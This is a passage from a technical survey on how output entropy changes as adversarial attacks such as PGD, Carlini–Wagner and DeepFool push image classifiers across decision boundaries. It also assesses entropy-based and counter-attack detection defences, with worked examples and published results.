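where the sum runs over the remaining classes and $g_i$ is how far class $i$ trails the strongest rival. If the others are far behind, this is close to 1/2, as at an ordinary two-class boundary. If all the losers started level, every $g_i$ is zero and the point slides straight into the junction, where each of the $L$ classes has probability $1/L$. A detector that rejects low non-maximal entropy would thus block the short route to the nearest boundary. The attacker would have to travel further and arrive with a prediction so unsure that a check on confidence could catch it.

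This argument has two gaps. With three classes, holding one number constant fixes the attacker's path, but with more classes the attacker can still move in other directions, except at the maximum. The theorem also covers the path only up to the boundary. An attacker who continues into the new class's region can look for a point where the other classes are equally probable, and there both confidence and non-maximal entropy are high.

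To bring the entropy among the losing classes near its maximum on clean images, Pang, Du and colleagues replaced ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy. The training target gives the true class zero and every other class $1/(L-1)$, so the network learns to rank the true class last and the others equally. At test time, they reverse the sign of the logits before the softmax, which puts the true class first. Label smoothing also evens out the probabilities of the losing classes, but reverse cross-entropy does so while letting the top probability approach one. If the reverse network is within $\alpha$ of its target on an image, the probabilities of any two losing classes differ by at most $2\alpha^2(L-1)^2$ after the sign change. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, that bound is 0.00016. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, with an error rate of 7.02 percent against 7.13 percent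 for ordinary training.

Total entropy could not replace non-maximal entropy in this detector. When the top probability $p$ is high, non-maximal entropy contributes little to the total because it is multiplied by $1-p$. At $p = 0.99$, raising non-maximal entropy from zero to its maximum adds only 0.022 nats.

The table gives CIFAR-10 detection scores for three quantities: confidence (the top probability), non-maximal entropy, and kernel density, which measures how similar an image's last-layer features are to those of training images from the predicted class. For each quantity, a low value is taken as a sign of an attack, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to have higher values than clean ones. Each cell gives the score under ordinary training, then under reverse cross-entropy.

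| Attack | Confidence | Non-maximal entropy | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.715 / 0.926 | 0.669 / 0.914 | 0.997 / 0.980 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.646 / 0.702 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 0.164 / 0.641 | 0.371 / 0.778 | 0.842 / 0.939 |
| Saliency map (JSMA) | 0.992 / 0.995 | 0.273 / 0.919 | 0.858 / 0.954 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 / 0.996 | 0.502 / 0.947 | 0.953 / 0.982 |
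| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.288 / 0.536 | 0.754 / 0.918 |

The basic iterative method is closely related to PGD and starts from the clean image. The least-likely-class attack is its targeted version. JSMA changes one pixel value at a time. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and its high-confidence version also requires the wrong class to lead by 10 logits.

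Under ordinary training, non-maximal entropy is a poor signal, and its direction depends on the attack. It tends to be lower for attacked images under FGSM and higher under JSMA, so choosing a detection rule requires knowing the attack. Training with reverse cross-entropy makes the direction consistent. Non-maximal entropy then works best against FGSM, JSMA and the plain Carlini–Wagner attack, but is close to chance against the high-confidence version. That fits the theorem's limit, since the high-confidence attack doesn't stop at the boundary. Kernel density does better in almost every case, and the paper describes it as combining information from confidence and non-maximal entropy.

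The attackers in that table did not know about the detector. Pang, Du and colleagues also ran a version of Carlini–Wagner designed to fool the kernel-density check. On CIFAR-10, only 12 percent of its images still had a density below the training median with reverse cross-entropy training, compared with none with ordinary training. But the average distortion was about three times as large with reverse cross-entropy, at 3.89 compared with 1.26 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and they argue that people could see the resulting noise.

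In an early, favourable response, Wiyatno and colleagues called training losses that constrain the attacker an interesting area to explore. Two papers from the same year, *Complement Objective Training* (2019) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (2019), also evened out the probabilities of the losing classes during training, but to improve accuracy and robustness rather than detection.

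Later evaluations cast doubt on such results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed how to turn any detector that withstands perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that withstands $\varepsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search is too slow to be practical, but the conversion helps to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

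*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the 2017 paper, tested kernel density on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 100-step PGD with ten restarts. The AUROC was 0.588 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.535 at 16/255. These results aren't directly comparable with those of 2017, because the network did not use reverse cross-entropy and the task was to reject misclassified inputs, attacked or not. Still, they suggest that the near-perfect scores of 2017 don't carry over to every setting.

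### How much entropy it takes

High total entropy alone cannot establish that an input is close to several boundaries, as two ten-class outputs show. The 0.70 output has an entropy of 1.27 nats, and every rival trails the top class by 3 logits. An output that gives four classes 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has almost the same entropy, 1.28 nats, but it is close to a three-way tie because its two nearest rivals trail by only 0.29 and 0.69 logits. The top-versus-rest split and the spread among losing classes also contribute similar amounts of entropy in both cases, 0.61 and 0.66 nats for the first output and 0.67 and 0.61 for the second. The top probabilities, 0.70 and 0.40, do distinguish the two outputs.

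Entropy limits the margin only loosely until it is close to its maximum. For a given entropy, the margin is largest when all the losing classes are equally probable. In a ten-class model, an entropy of 2.0 nats still allows a margin of 1.8, and 2.2 nats allows 1.15. The top class must approach a tie only as the entropy nears its maximum of 2.303, and the tie is then with all nine other classes. A thousand-class model can have the same entropy as a ten-way tie while giving one class a probability of 0.75, with a margin of 8.

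The sorted logits are more informative, because they show how many rivals are within, say, one unit of the leader. Converting those gaps into distances still requires the slope for each pair of classes. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) measures distance directly in the last layer's features, where the boundaries are flat. The method finds the nearest point where the leading class ties with one or more chosen rivals and no other class scores higher. For a single rival in a thousand-dimensional feature space, this takes about 50 milliseconds. Sometimes no such point exists, because some pairs of classes share no boundary and an input can pass from one to the other only through a third class. These distances are in feature space, so a short one doesn't determine how far the pixels must change.

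## How entropy moves step by step when an attack keeps raising the loss

When an iterative attack keeps raising the loss, each step brings the input nearer to a boundary and raises entropy, but only until the label flips. Step 3 of the argument, that entropy keeps rising with each further step, therefore holds only up to that point. After the flip, further steps usually carry the input away from the boundary it has just crossed and into the wrong class's region. Entropy then falls again, sometimes below its value on the clean input.

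### How entropy responds to each logit

Raising one logit $z_i$ raises the probability of class $i$ and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the derivative of the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -\sum_j (\ln p_j + 1)\,p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i) = -p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

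The result is positive when $p_i$ is below $e^{-H}$ and negative when it is above. Since $e^{H}$ is the effective number of candidate classes, $e^{-H}$ is the share each would have if that many classes split the probability equally. Raising a class's logit spreads the probability out if the class has less than this share and concentrates it if the class has more. The leading class never has less than $e^{-H}$, because entropy is at least $-\ln p_{\max}$, so a small increase in the top logit can't raise entropy.

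An attack step moves all the logits at once, and for small steps the effects add up. With two classes, the sum is simple. If $m$ is the true class's logit minus the wrong class's, and $p$ is the true class's probability, then

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -p(1-p)\,m\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

Entropy therefore rises as $m$ moves towards zero and falls as $m$ moves away from it. An attack that keeps lowering $m$ from a positive value raises entropy until $m$ reaches zero, then lowers it.

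### A worked example with three classes

Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and each step of an attack lowers its logit by 1.5, raises the second class's logit by 1 and leaves the third class's logit unchanged.

| Step | Logits | True class's probability | Second class's probability | Loss | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.107 |
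| 1 | (4.5, 3, 0) | 0.810 | 0.181 | 0.21 | 0.522 |
| 2 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.265 | 0.721 | 1.33 | 0.645 |
| 3 | (1.5, 5, 0) | 0.029 | 0.964 | 3.54 | 0.171 |
| 4 | (0, 6, 0) | 0.002 | 0.995 | 6.00 | 0.035 |

At step 0, $e^{-H}$ is 0.90. The true class's probability is above this value and the second class's is far below it, so lowering the true class's logit and raising the second class's logit both increase entropy. At step 2, $e^{-H}$ is 0.52, and the true class's probability is now below it while the second class's is above it. The same logit changes now reduce entropy, at a rate of 0.50 nats per step.

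Entropy peaks between steps 1 and 2, almost exactly where the first two classes tie. At the tie, the logits are (3.6, 3.6, 0) and the entropy is 0.755 nats, slightly above $\ln 2$ because the third class still has about 1 percent of the probability. The loss is only 0.71 there and keeps rising to 6.00, by which point the entropy is a third of what it was on the clean input. A detector that flagged high entropy would therefore give the finished adversarial example a lower suspicion score than the original image.

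### Why one wrong class usually takes over

An attacker could in principle maximise cross-entropy while leaving several wrong classes level, and entropy would stay high. The gradient of the loss works against this. Croce and Hein write it as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

A step up this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. The most probable wrong class therefore gets the largest increase, which raises its probability and makes its next increase larger.

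The effect is easiest to calculate for an idealised attacker who can move each logit independently, at exactly the rates in the formula. Once two wrong classes hold nearly all the probability, the gap $g$ between their logits grows at a rate of $\tanh(g/2)$, so any lead widens, though an exact tie would last. Entropy $H$ falls whenever the true class's probability is below $e^{-H}$, because lowering the true logit then reduces entropy, and raising every logit in proportion to its probability never increases it.

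In a real attack, the attacker can't move one logit without moving others, because the logits share most of the network's features. PGD also keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and has to stay within its perturbation budget. The formula therefore explains why attacks tend to produce confident errors, but it doesn't guarantee them.

The tendency also depends on the choice of loss. Croce and Hein propose an alternative, the difference of logits ratio. Once the true class has fallen below third place, it equals

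$$\frac{z_{(1)} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Doubling every logit leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attacker gains nothing from confidence alone. Pulling the third-placed class up towards the first does increase it. With the true class at 0, wrong logits of 6, 1 and 0.5 give a ratio of 1.1, while 6, 5.9 and 5.8 give a ratio of 30 and an entropy of about 1.1 nats. Croce and Hein compared losses by how many images the attacks fooled, not by the entropy of the results, but the formula shows that an attack can keep raising some losses without driving entropy down.

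### Steps that jump over the peak

With two classes, entropy is above 0.5 nats only while the logits are within 1.39 of each other, which gives a window 2.77 wide in the difference between them. If each attack step changes this difference by 10, the chance that any step lands inside the window is roughly 28 percent.

The three-class example shows the same problem. With steps twice as long, the recorded entropies would be 0.107, 0.645 and 0.035. With a single step four times the original length, they would be only 0.107 and 0.035, and entropy would seem only to have fallen. The input still crosses the boundary between those two points, but nobody evaluates the network there.

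The number of steps also doesn't measure an attack's progress. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven fixed step sizes from a hundredth of the perturbation budget to twice the budget. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which didn't give better final results. Entropy presumably changes little after the loss levels off, but the curves show the best loss so far, so they would not reveal whether the input kept changing.

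Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD, starts with large steps and halves them if progress has slowed at checkpoints, which are set by the total number of iterations allowed. When more iterations are allowed, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Iteration 20 of a 25-iteration run is therefore at a different stage of the attack from iteration 20 of a 1,000-iteration run, and the output entropy may differ between them.

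Unlike PGD, FGSM never recomputes the gradient, so with a larger budget its single step can overshoot the region where the gradient was useful. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) records average confidence under FGSM for all the distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small architectures. As the budget grew, confidence in the true class fell, while confidence in the predicted class did not follow a single trend and dropped again at larger budgets.

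### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack can have a higher peak, because the target often starts well behind other classes. Suppose the attacker in the example wants the third class, and each step takes 1.5 from the true class's logit and adds 1.5 to the target's:

| Step | Logits | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 2, 0) | 0.107 |
| 1 | (4.5, 2, 1.5) | 0.437 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 3) | 1.017 |
| 3 | (1.5, 2, 4.5) | 0.437 |
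| 4 | (0, 2, 6) | 0.107 |

When the true class and the target tie, the original runner-up still has 16 percent of the probability, which takes the entropy to 1.017 nats, compared with 0.755 in the untargeted case. (A real attack would also push the runner-up down, in proportion to its probability, so the peak would be somewhat lower.)

Entropy is more predictable at the end of a targeted attack. The loss is $-\ln p_t$, where $t$ is the target class, and it reaches zero only when the target has all the probability. Once the target has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is at most 0.078 nats with ten classes and 0.125 with a thousand. An untargeted attack doesn't limit the entropy this way, because its loss can grow indefinitely while two wrong classes remain tied.

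Targeted and untargeted attacks also lose their gradients at opposite ends of the attack. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy approaches zero once the network is confident in the target. By Croce and Hein's formula, the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy vanishes when the network is very confident in the true class, before the attack has made progress. It has close to its full weight once the network is confident in a wrong class. A targeted attack therefore slows down by itself after reaching low entropy, while an untargeted one can keep raising the loss until it reaches its budget.

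### Published curves of confidence and uncertainty

Few papers plot entropy at each step of an attack. More papers plot confidence, and those curves mostly show the same shift from one confident answer to another.

In their 2020 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues ran a targeted iterative attack for 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the probability of the original class fell, while that of the target class rose and ended above 0.9. They divide the path into three zones: high confidence in a class other than the target, a middle zone where no class reaches 0.9, and high confidence in the target. They write that the image "inevitably passes through" the middle zone. This is strictly true only of a continuous path, because a large step could skip the zone. Any output in the middle zone has an entropy above 0.325 nats.

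A curve of average probabilities can't show how high entropy rises for a single image. Suppose the average probabilities of the two classes are both 0.5 at some step. Every image might be on a boundary, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, or half the images might still be confidently right and the other half already confidently wrong, with an entropy near zero for all of them. The second possibility matters because the predicted label changes at very different times for different images. In a follow-up experiment with a fixed step multiplier and four kinds of loss, the label first changed after an average of 80 to 134 iterations, depending on the loss, with standard deviations of 37 to 73. Averaging the entropy of each image would distinguish the two cases, but it would still flatten the peaks because they would occur at different steps.

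Curves from another experiment rise much more abruptly. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) attacked the same type of network, ResNet-50, with two targeted methods and recorded the highest logit and its probability over 100 steps. The average confidence reached about 100 percent within a few steps, but the highest logit kept rising, especially under a Carlini–Wagner attack set to make the target lead by 40 logits. The network classified three successively stronger adversarial versions of an arctic fox photograph as "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits differed greatly.

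Entropy was close to zero and barely changing for most of that attack, so low entropy alone can't show whether an attack has taken 10 steps or 100. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) had already made the same point about confidence. It also described attacks that raise two classes together, which produces strong activations with less confidence.

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, come closer to a per-step curve of uncertainty for a single image. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with different neurons randomly switched off, and measured how much the predictions varied. In an attack on one MNIST digit, the label flipped at the fourth step, and the uncertainty later fell below its level at the flip. The later decline resembles the calculated one, although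 this is only one digit and the measure is variance between predictions, not output entropy.

Li and Gal (2017) provide a counterexample in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*. They plotted entropy against the number of steps in a targeted attack on dropout networks trained on MNIST, and it kept rising. They measured the entropy of the average output of many randomly thinned networks. This average can stay spread out when the networks disagree, even if each is confident, so the derivation for a single softmax output doesn't determine how its entropy should change.

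### Distance from the boundary during an attack

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) uses two endpoints of the same attack, the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM-A stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the average number needed for misclassification. A claim that adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary might hold for BIM-A but not for BIM-B.

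In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured the distance to the nearest decision boundary for PGD, which continues after the predicted label changes. They attacked a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, just enough to make it misclassify almost every image. They then drew a straight line from each clean image to its adversarial example and searched for the nearest boundary from points along that line, using DeepFool with an added binary search to locate the crossing precisely.

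On average, the true class and the final wrong class tied 43 percent of the way along the line from the clean image to the adversarial example, so more than half of the perturbation lay beyond that point. The distance to the nearest boundary shrank up to the tie and then grew. It averaged 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for adversarial examples.

This is direct evidence against step 3. Nearness to the boundary was the reason for expecting high entropy, and these adversarial examples were further from the boundary than the original images. This doesn't prove that entropy was lower at the end, because entropy also depends on how steep the logits are. The straight line also simplifies the attack's actual route, which bends as the gradient changes.

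### What a PGD trajectory shows about the loss

Durgule's 20-step recordings of PGD on Fashion-MNIST include the loss and the step of the first failure, but not entropy. They still show where an attack is likely to be in the rise and fall of entropy.

The average loss rose through the early steps and levelled off before step 20 for both budgets Durgule tested, 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For the normally trained network at a budget of 0.1, failures were concentrated at the first update. The true and wrong classes must usually have tied within or before that single step of 0.025, where the recording has no point. An entropy plot for this model could therefore miss most of the peaks and show only the decline, with up to 19 more steps past the boundary.

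Of the two adversarially trained networks, the one trained at a budget of 0.1 failed at widely scattered steps on some images and resisted the attack on others. The network trained at 0.2 resisted the whole attack on a large number of images. In a separate test with three random restarts at a budget of 0.1, the two networks still correctly classified about 85 and 89 percent of the images they had originally classified correctly.

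Their average losses at the last step were only 0.388 and 0.440. If every image had the same loss, the true class would have probabilities of 0.68 and 0.64, and the entropies would be at least 0.63 nats. Individual images probably differ from this, because a few failures with high loss can raise the average a lot. But an image whose true class still leads when the attack ends has not reached the decline, and more steps within the same budget may never take it there.

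Even on one network, some images can be past the entropy peak at a given step while others have not yet reached it. Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks often needed fewer than 10 iterations. Even on defended models, most needed few iterations compared with the maximum allowed. Some images, though, took thousands.

### Low entropy across different attacks

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of loss and entropy. It reports that a network's output often has low entropy when it misclassifies an adversarial example, and that stronger attacks produce lower entropy. The paper calls these two regularities the low entropy prior.

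When clean and PGD-attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were grouped by entropy, errors among the clean images became more common as entropy rose. Among the attacked images, the error rate was high even at very low entropies. An entropy of 0.05 nats is therefore good evidence that a prediction is right only if tampering can be ruled out.

For the second, they compared seven attacks: FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of PGD, AutoAttack (Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks), Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, and an attack that shifts pixels' positions instead of changing their colours. They used two strengths, 4/255 and 8/255, and plotted the average loss against the entropy. The correlation was negative on all three datasets. Most attacks had high loss and low entropy, while a few weaker ones tended towards low loss and high entropy.

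The points in this plot are the endpoints of different attacks, so they don't show how entropy changes from step to step for any image. A weak attack's endpoint may not resemble a strong attack's halfway point. FGSM takes one large step that PGD would never take, and DeepFool is designed to stop near the boundary. The correlation therefore doesn't show that entropy falls throughout an attack. The three-class example shows how the correlation can be negative across finished attacks even though entropy rises at first.

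Part of the correlation is arithmetic. With two classes, the loss fixes the true class's probability and therefore the entropy:

| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Entropy rises with loss up to the tie and falls beyond it. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, PGD reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to below 0.5 percent on these three datasets, so nearly all the attacked images were past the tie. A comparison restricted to successful attacks would show only the part where entropy falls as loss rises. With more than two classes, the relationship is less strict, because two wrong classes can tie even when the loss is high. The low entropies observed suggest that such ties were uncommon.

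Before trying to repair an image, Ma and colleagues' defence checks whether it looks clean. The image passes only if its entropy and its loss on an auxiliary task are both below the averages for clean images. The network learned this auxiliary task alongside classification; it could be reconstructing the image, for example, or giving consistent predictions after a transformation. The check seems at first to contradict their finding that attacks produce low entropy, because it treats low entropy as a sign of a clean image.

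The two are compatible because the first regularity concerns the error rate at a given entropy. It doesn't imply that attacked images have lower entropy than clean ones, which also tend to have low entropy on a well-trained network. Since an image has to pass both checks, the entropy check can only add to the images flagged. It can catch an attacked image whose output entropy is still high. A PGD image that the network misclassifies with low entropy will pass, and only the auxiliary loss can then detect it. Ma and colleagues found that adding entropy improved detection. The two checks together were 83 to 88 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, so this accuracy can't be credited to entropy alone.

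The repair reverses the attack's path. It first changes the image to raise entropy, which Ma and colleagues describe as pulling the image back towards the decision boundary. It then lowers entropy again to try to move the image into the correct region. They tested these two stages without the auxiliary loss on two CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy under PGD rose from 1.6 to 19.2 percent on one and from 0.2 to 23.5 percent on the other, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83 to 42 percent and from 86 to 45 percent.

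Entropy could therefore be used to move some images back to the boundary, but it was a poor guide to which side they belonged on. Lowering entropy favours whichever class already has the highest probability, and the formula for entropy does not include the true label. The complete method, with the auxiliary loss and repeated rounds, reached 31.5 and 62.4 percent under PGD.

Ma and colleagues also note exceptions to the low-entropy prior. On CIFAR-100, images produced by Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which aim for small perturbations, overlapped with clean images on both of the filter's measures. Adversarial patches, which cover part of the picture with a visible pattern (half the image in this test), did not show low-entropy misclassification either. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a patch having to work on many images, whereas PGD fits its perturbation to one.

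## Attacks and models for which entropy rises and stays high

An attack that keeps raising the loss usually pushes entropy up to a peak and then down again, because the input continues past the decision boundary. Entropy doesn't fall again if the attack stops at the boundary, moves along it, or maximises entropy directly. Entropy can also stay high because a loss-maximising attack has stalled, in which case the model may look robust only because the attack is weak.

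### Attacks that stop just across the boundary

DeepFool ends close to a tie by design, since it overshoots the boundary by only 2 percent of the perturbation. If the logit margin shrinks at a constant rate, an image that starts with a margin of 6 ends with the wrong class ahead by 0.12. The output entropy is then at least 0.691 nats, almost the $\ln 2$ of an even tie. Even with a starting margin of 20, the final entropy is at least 0.67 nats.

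The Carlini–Wagner attack gets there by a different route. It looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_2^2 + a\,f(x), \qquad f(x) = \max\{\, z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i + \kappa,\; 0 \,\}$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $y$ is its true class and $a$ sets the weight of the penalty $f$. The number $\kappa$ is the confidence setting. When it is zero, the penalty is positive while the true class leads and vanishes as soon as another class overtakes it. From then on only the distance term matters, so the next step pulls the image back towards the original. If the image slips back into the correct region, the penalty returns and pushes it out again. The attack therefore hovers around the tie.

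The penalty stays active until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$ logits, so raising $\kappa$ requires a larger lead. The table shows the lowest and highest final entropy of a ten-class model for each $\kappa$ when the winning class leads its strongest rival by exactly $\kappa$. The lowest value assumes one rival has all the remaining probability, and the highest assumes all nine rivals share it equally.

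| Confidence setting $\kappa$ | Lowest final entropy (nats) | Highest final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 2.229 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 1.895 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |

These limits apply to the targeted version, in which the target class must lead every other class. The untargeted version only requires a wrong class to lead the true class, so a second wrong class could remain tied with the first and keep entropy high.

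Readers can't predict the final entropy of a Carlini–Wagner attack if the experiment is reported without the attack's confidence setting. In Pang, Du and colleagues' 2017 tests, a low top probability identified the plain attack almost perfectly, but when the attack required the wrong class to lead by 10 logits, adversarial examples tended to have higher top probabilities than clean inputs.

### Attacking the image a second time

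In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) proved that a successful Carlini–Wagner attack converges to the boundary when $\kappa$ is zero. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each.

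With suitably shrinking steps, the attack converges to a stationary point, where no direction lowers the objective. That point can't be strictly inside a wrong class's region, because the penalty is zero there and moving towards the clean image always lowers the objective. So if the attack succeeds, its limit $x^*$ must be on the boundary.

Rottmann and colleagues then start a second attack, the counter attack, from the final image $x_k$ of the first. If $x_k$ is close enough to $x^*$, the counter attack takes small enough steps and its penalty is large enough, the distance it needs to flip the label back is at most

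$$8\,\lVert x_k - x^* \rVert$$

This bound gets closer to zero as the first attack runs longer, but a clean image almost never lies exactly on a boundary. A detector that uses the length of the counter attack therefore approaches an AUROC of 1.

The theorem is about distance, but it places the attack's limit on the boundary, which implies that entropy approaches a value of at least $\ln 2$. In a steep network, an attack that stops slightly early can still leave entropy low. The counter attack could then detect an image that an entropy threshold would miss.

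In experiments, the method worked well even where its assumptions were hard to check. Using Euclidean distance for both attacks, Rottmann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.991 on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images, and 0.960 on ImageNet, with 500 of each. When they mixed three measures of distance, the AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.997. They did not test higher confidence settings, although they expected some trace of the first attack to remain. They also did not claim that the detector was impossible to evade.

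The counter attack also returned 4,997 of the 5,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images and 486 of the 500 ImageNet images to their original class. The theory doesn't guarantee this with more than two classes. If the first attack usually ended at a junction, a third class would have been about as close as the original one, and many images would probably have ended up in that third class. The high return rates suggest these attacks mostly end at ties between two classes, where the entropy need not be much above 0.693 nats.

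Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use the closeness of adversarial examples to the decision boundary to recover the correct labels. They attack a suspected adversarial example until its label changes and take the new label as the correct one. They expect this to be harder for some black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients and can leave images further from the boundary.

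### Attacks that move along the boundary

Some attacks begin at the boundary, so entropy is high almost from the start. Morimoto and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack as keeping an image misclassified while moving it along the boundary towards the original. The attack aims to shrink the perturbation, and its procedure does not require entropy to rise as the perturbation shrinks.

The linear-region attack of Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, shows this most clearly. For each clean image, it first finds a nearby training image that the network assigns to another class, and searches the line between the two for the boundary. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so finding the smallest label-changing perturbation within one region is a standard convex problem, though it is very hard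 for the network as a whole. The attack solves the convex problem, samples a new point near the best solution so far, and repeats this in the new point's region. It checks 400 or 500 regions from each starting point.

The smallest change that flips a label only just flips it, so the resulting image normally lies on the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues report that at almost every iteration the attack has an image for which the network gives different classes the same probability, up to a small tolerance. The entropy of such an image is at least about 0.693 nats, regardless of which region it comes from. Entropy can vary above that level as other classes gain or lose probability, but there is no reason to expect a steady rise. Many of these images still clearly showed one class to a human viewer.

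The linear-region attack also shows that strong attacks don't always produce low entropy. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2, DeepFool left accuracy at 91.8 percent and PGD with 10,000 restarts left it at 53.6 percent. The linear-region attack reduced it to 3.2 percent, with images at or near a tie between classes. Ma and colleagues' finding that stronger attacks leave lower entropy applies to attacks ranked by their loss. An attack can also be strong because it finds smaller perturbations, which doesn't require the network to be confidently wrong.

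### Procedures that maximise entropy

Entropy rises by construction if a procedure uses it as the objective. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* builds its "high-entropy examples" with the update

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(p(x^t))\right)$$

This attack is PGD with entropy in place of the loss and no perturbation budget. It takes small steps up the gradient of entropy, so entropy rises. The update contains no label, so the attack doesn't aim for a misclassification. Its rising entropy is therefore no evidence about attacks with a different objective.

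These examples show where high entropy can be found. In a toy problem with two input dimensions and four classes, they spread out along the boundaries. An earlier method, designed to produce equal probabilities on all four classes, gathered its examples where all four meet. The wider spread suited the paper's purpose, which was to copy a network by querying it near its boundaries.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence may explain the difference, although the paper's notation obscures this. The paper writes the earlier objective as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, from the output $p$ to the uniform distribution. In that order, the divergence equals $\ln K - H(p)$, so minimising it is equivalent to maximising entropy. In the reverse order, minimising it raises logit $z_i$ at a rate of $1/K - p_i$, which is strong even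 for a class with almost no probability.

Suppose two of ten classes have probability 0.496 each and the other eight have 0.001 each. The reverse-divergence objective raises each small class's logit at a rate of 0.099, while the entropy objective raises it at a rate of only 0.006. Maximising entropy therefore pulls an input towards a two-way tie, but only weakly from there towards a junction, which matches the published picture. In a practical test, though, switching between the two objectives changed the copied network's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

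*Attacking Neural Networks with High Entropy Input Sampling* (DeRidder, 2022) uses entropy to guide an attack that needs no gradients. At each step, the attack adds random noise to make ten candidate images, estimates the entropy around each, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The current image is always among the candidates, so entropy shouldn't fall except through errors in the estimates. For most budgets on CIFAR-10, average entropy rose from 38 percent to over 60 percent on the thesis's scale in the first 30 steps, then levelled off.

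DeRidder takes this rise as a sign that the images end near neighbouring boundaries. The thesis prints the full output for three of them, from which the entropy and margin follow:

| Original class | Leading class | Runner-up | Entropy (nats) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Bird, 0.83 | Airplane, 0.06 | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| Ship | Cat, 0.65 | Frog, 0.21 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| Horse | Cat, 0.76 | Frog, 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.5 |

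All three outputs have higher entropy than an even two-way tie, but none is a tie. The outputs for the ship and the horse assign less than 1 percent of the probability to the original class, so these images are probably well past the boundary they first crossed. Much of their entropy comes from probability spread among the classes the model did not predict.

The attack reduced the network's accuracy from 91 to 11 percent with a perturbation budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. That budget is more than six times the 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 tests.

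### When the attack stalls

High entropy can also result from an attack that makes little progress. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) compared CIFAR-10 classifiers that had the same six-layer design but were trained by ordinary supervised learning, adversarial training or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained network guessed a class for each image, made half of its guesses at random, and learned only from the correct guesses.

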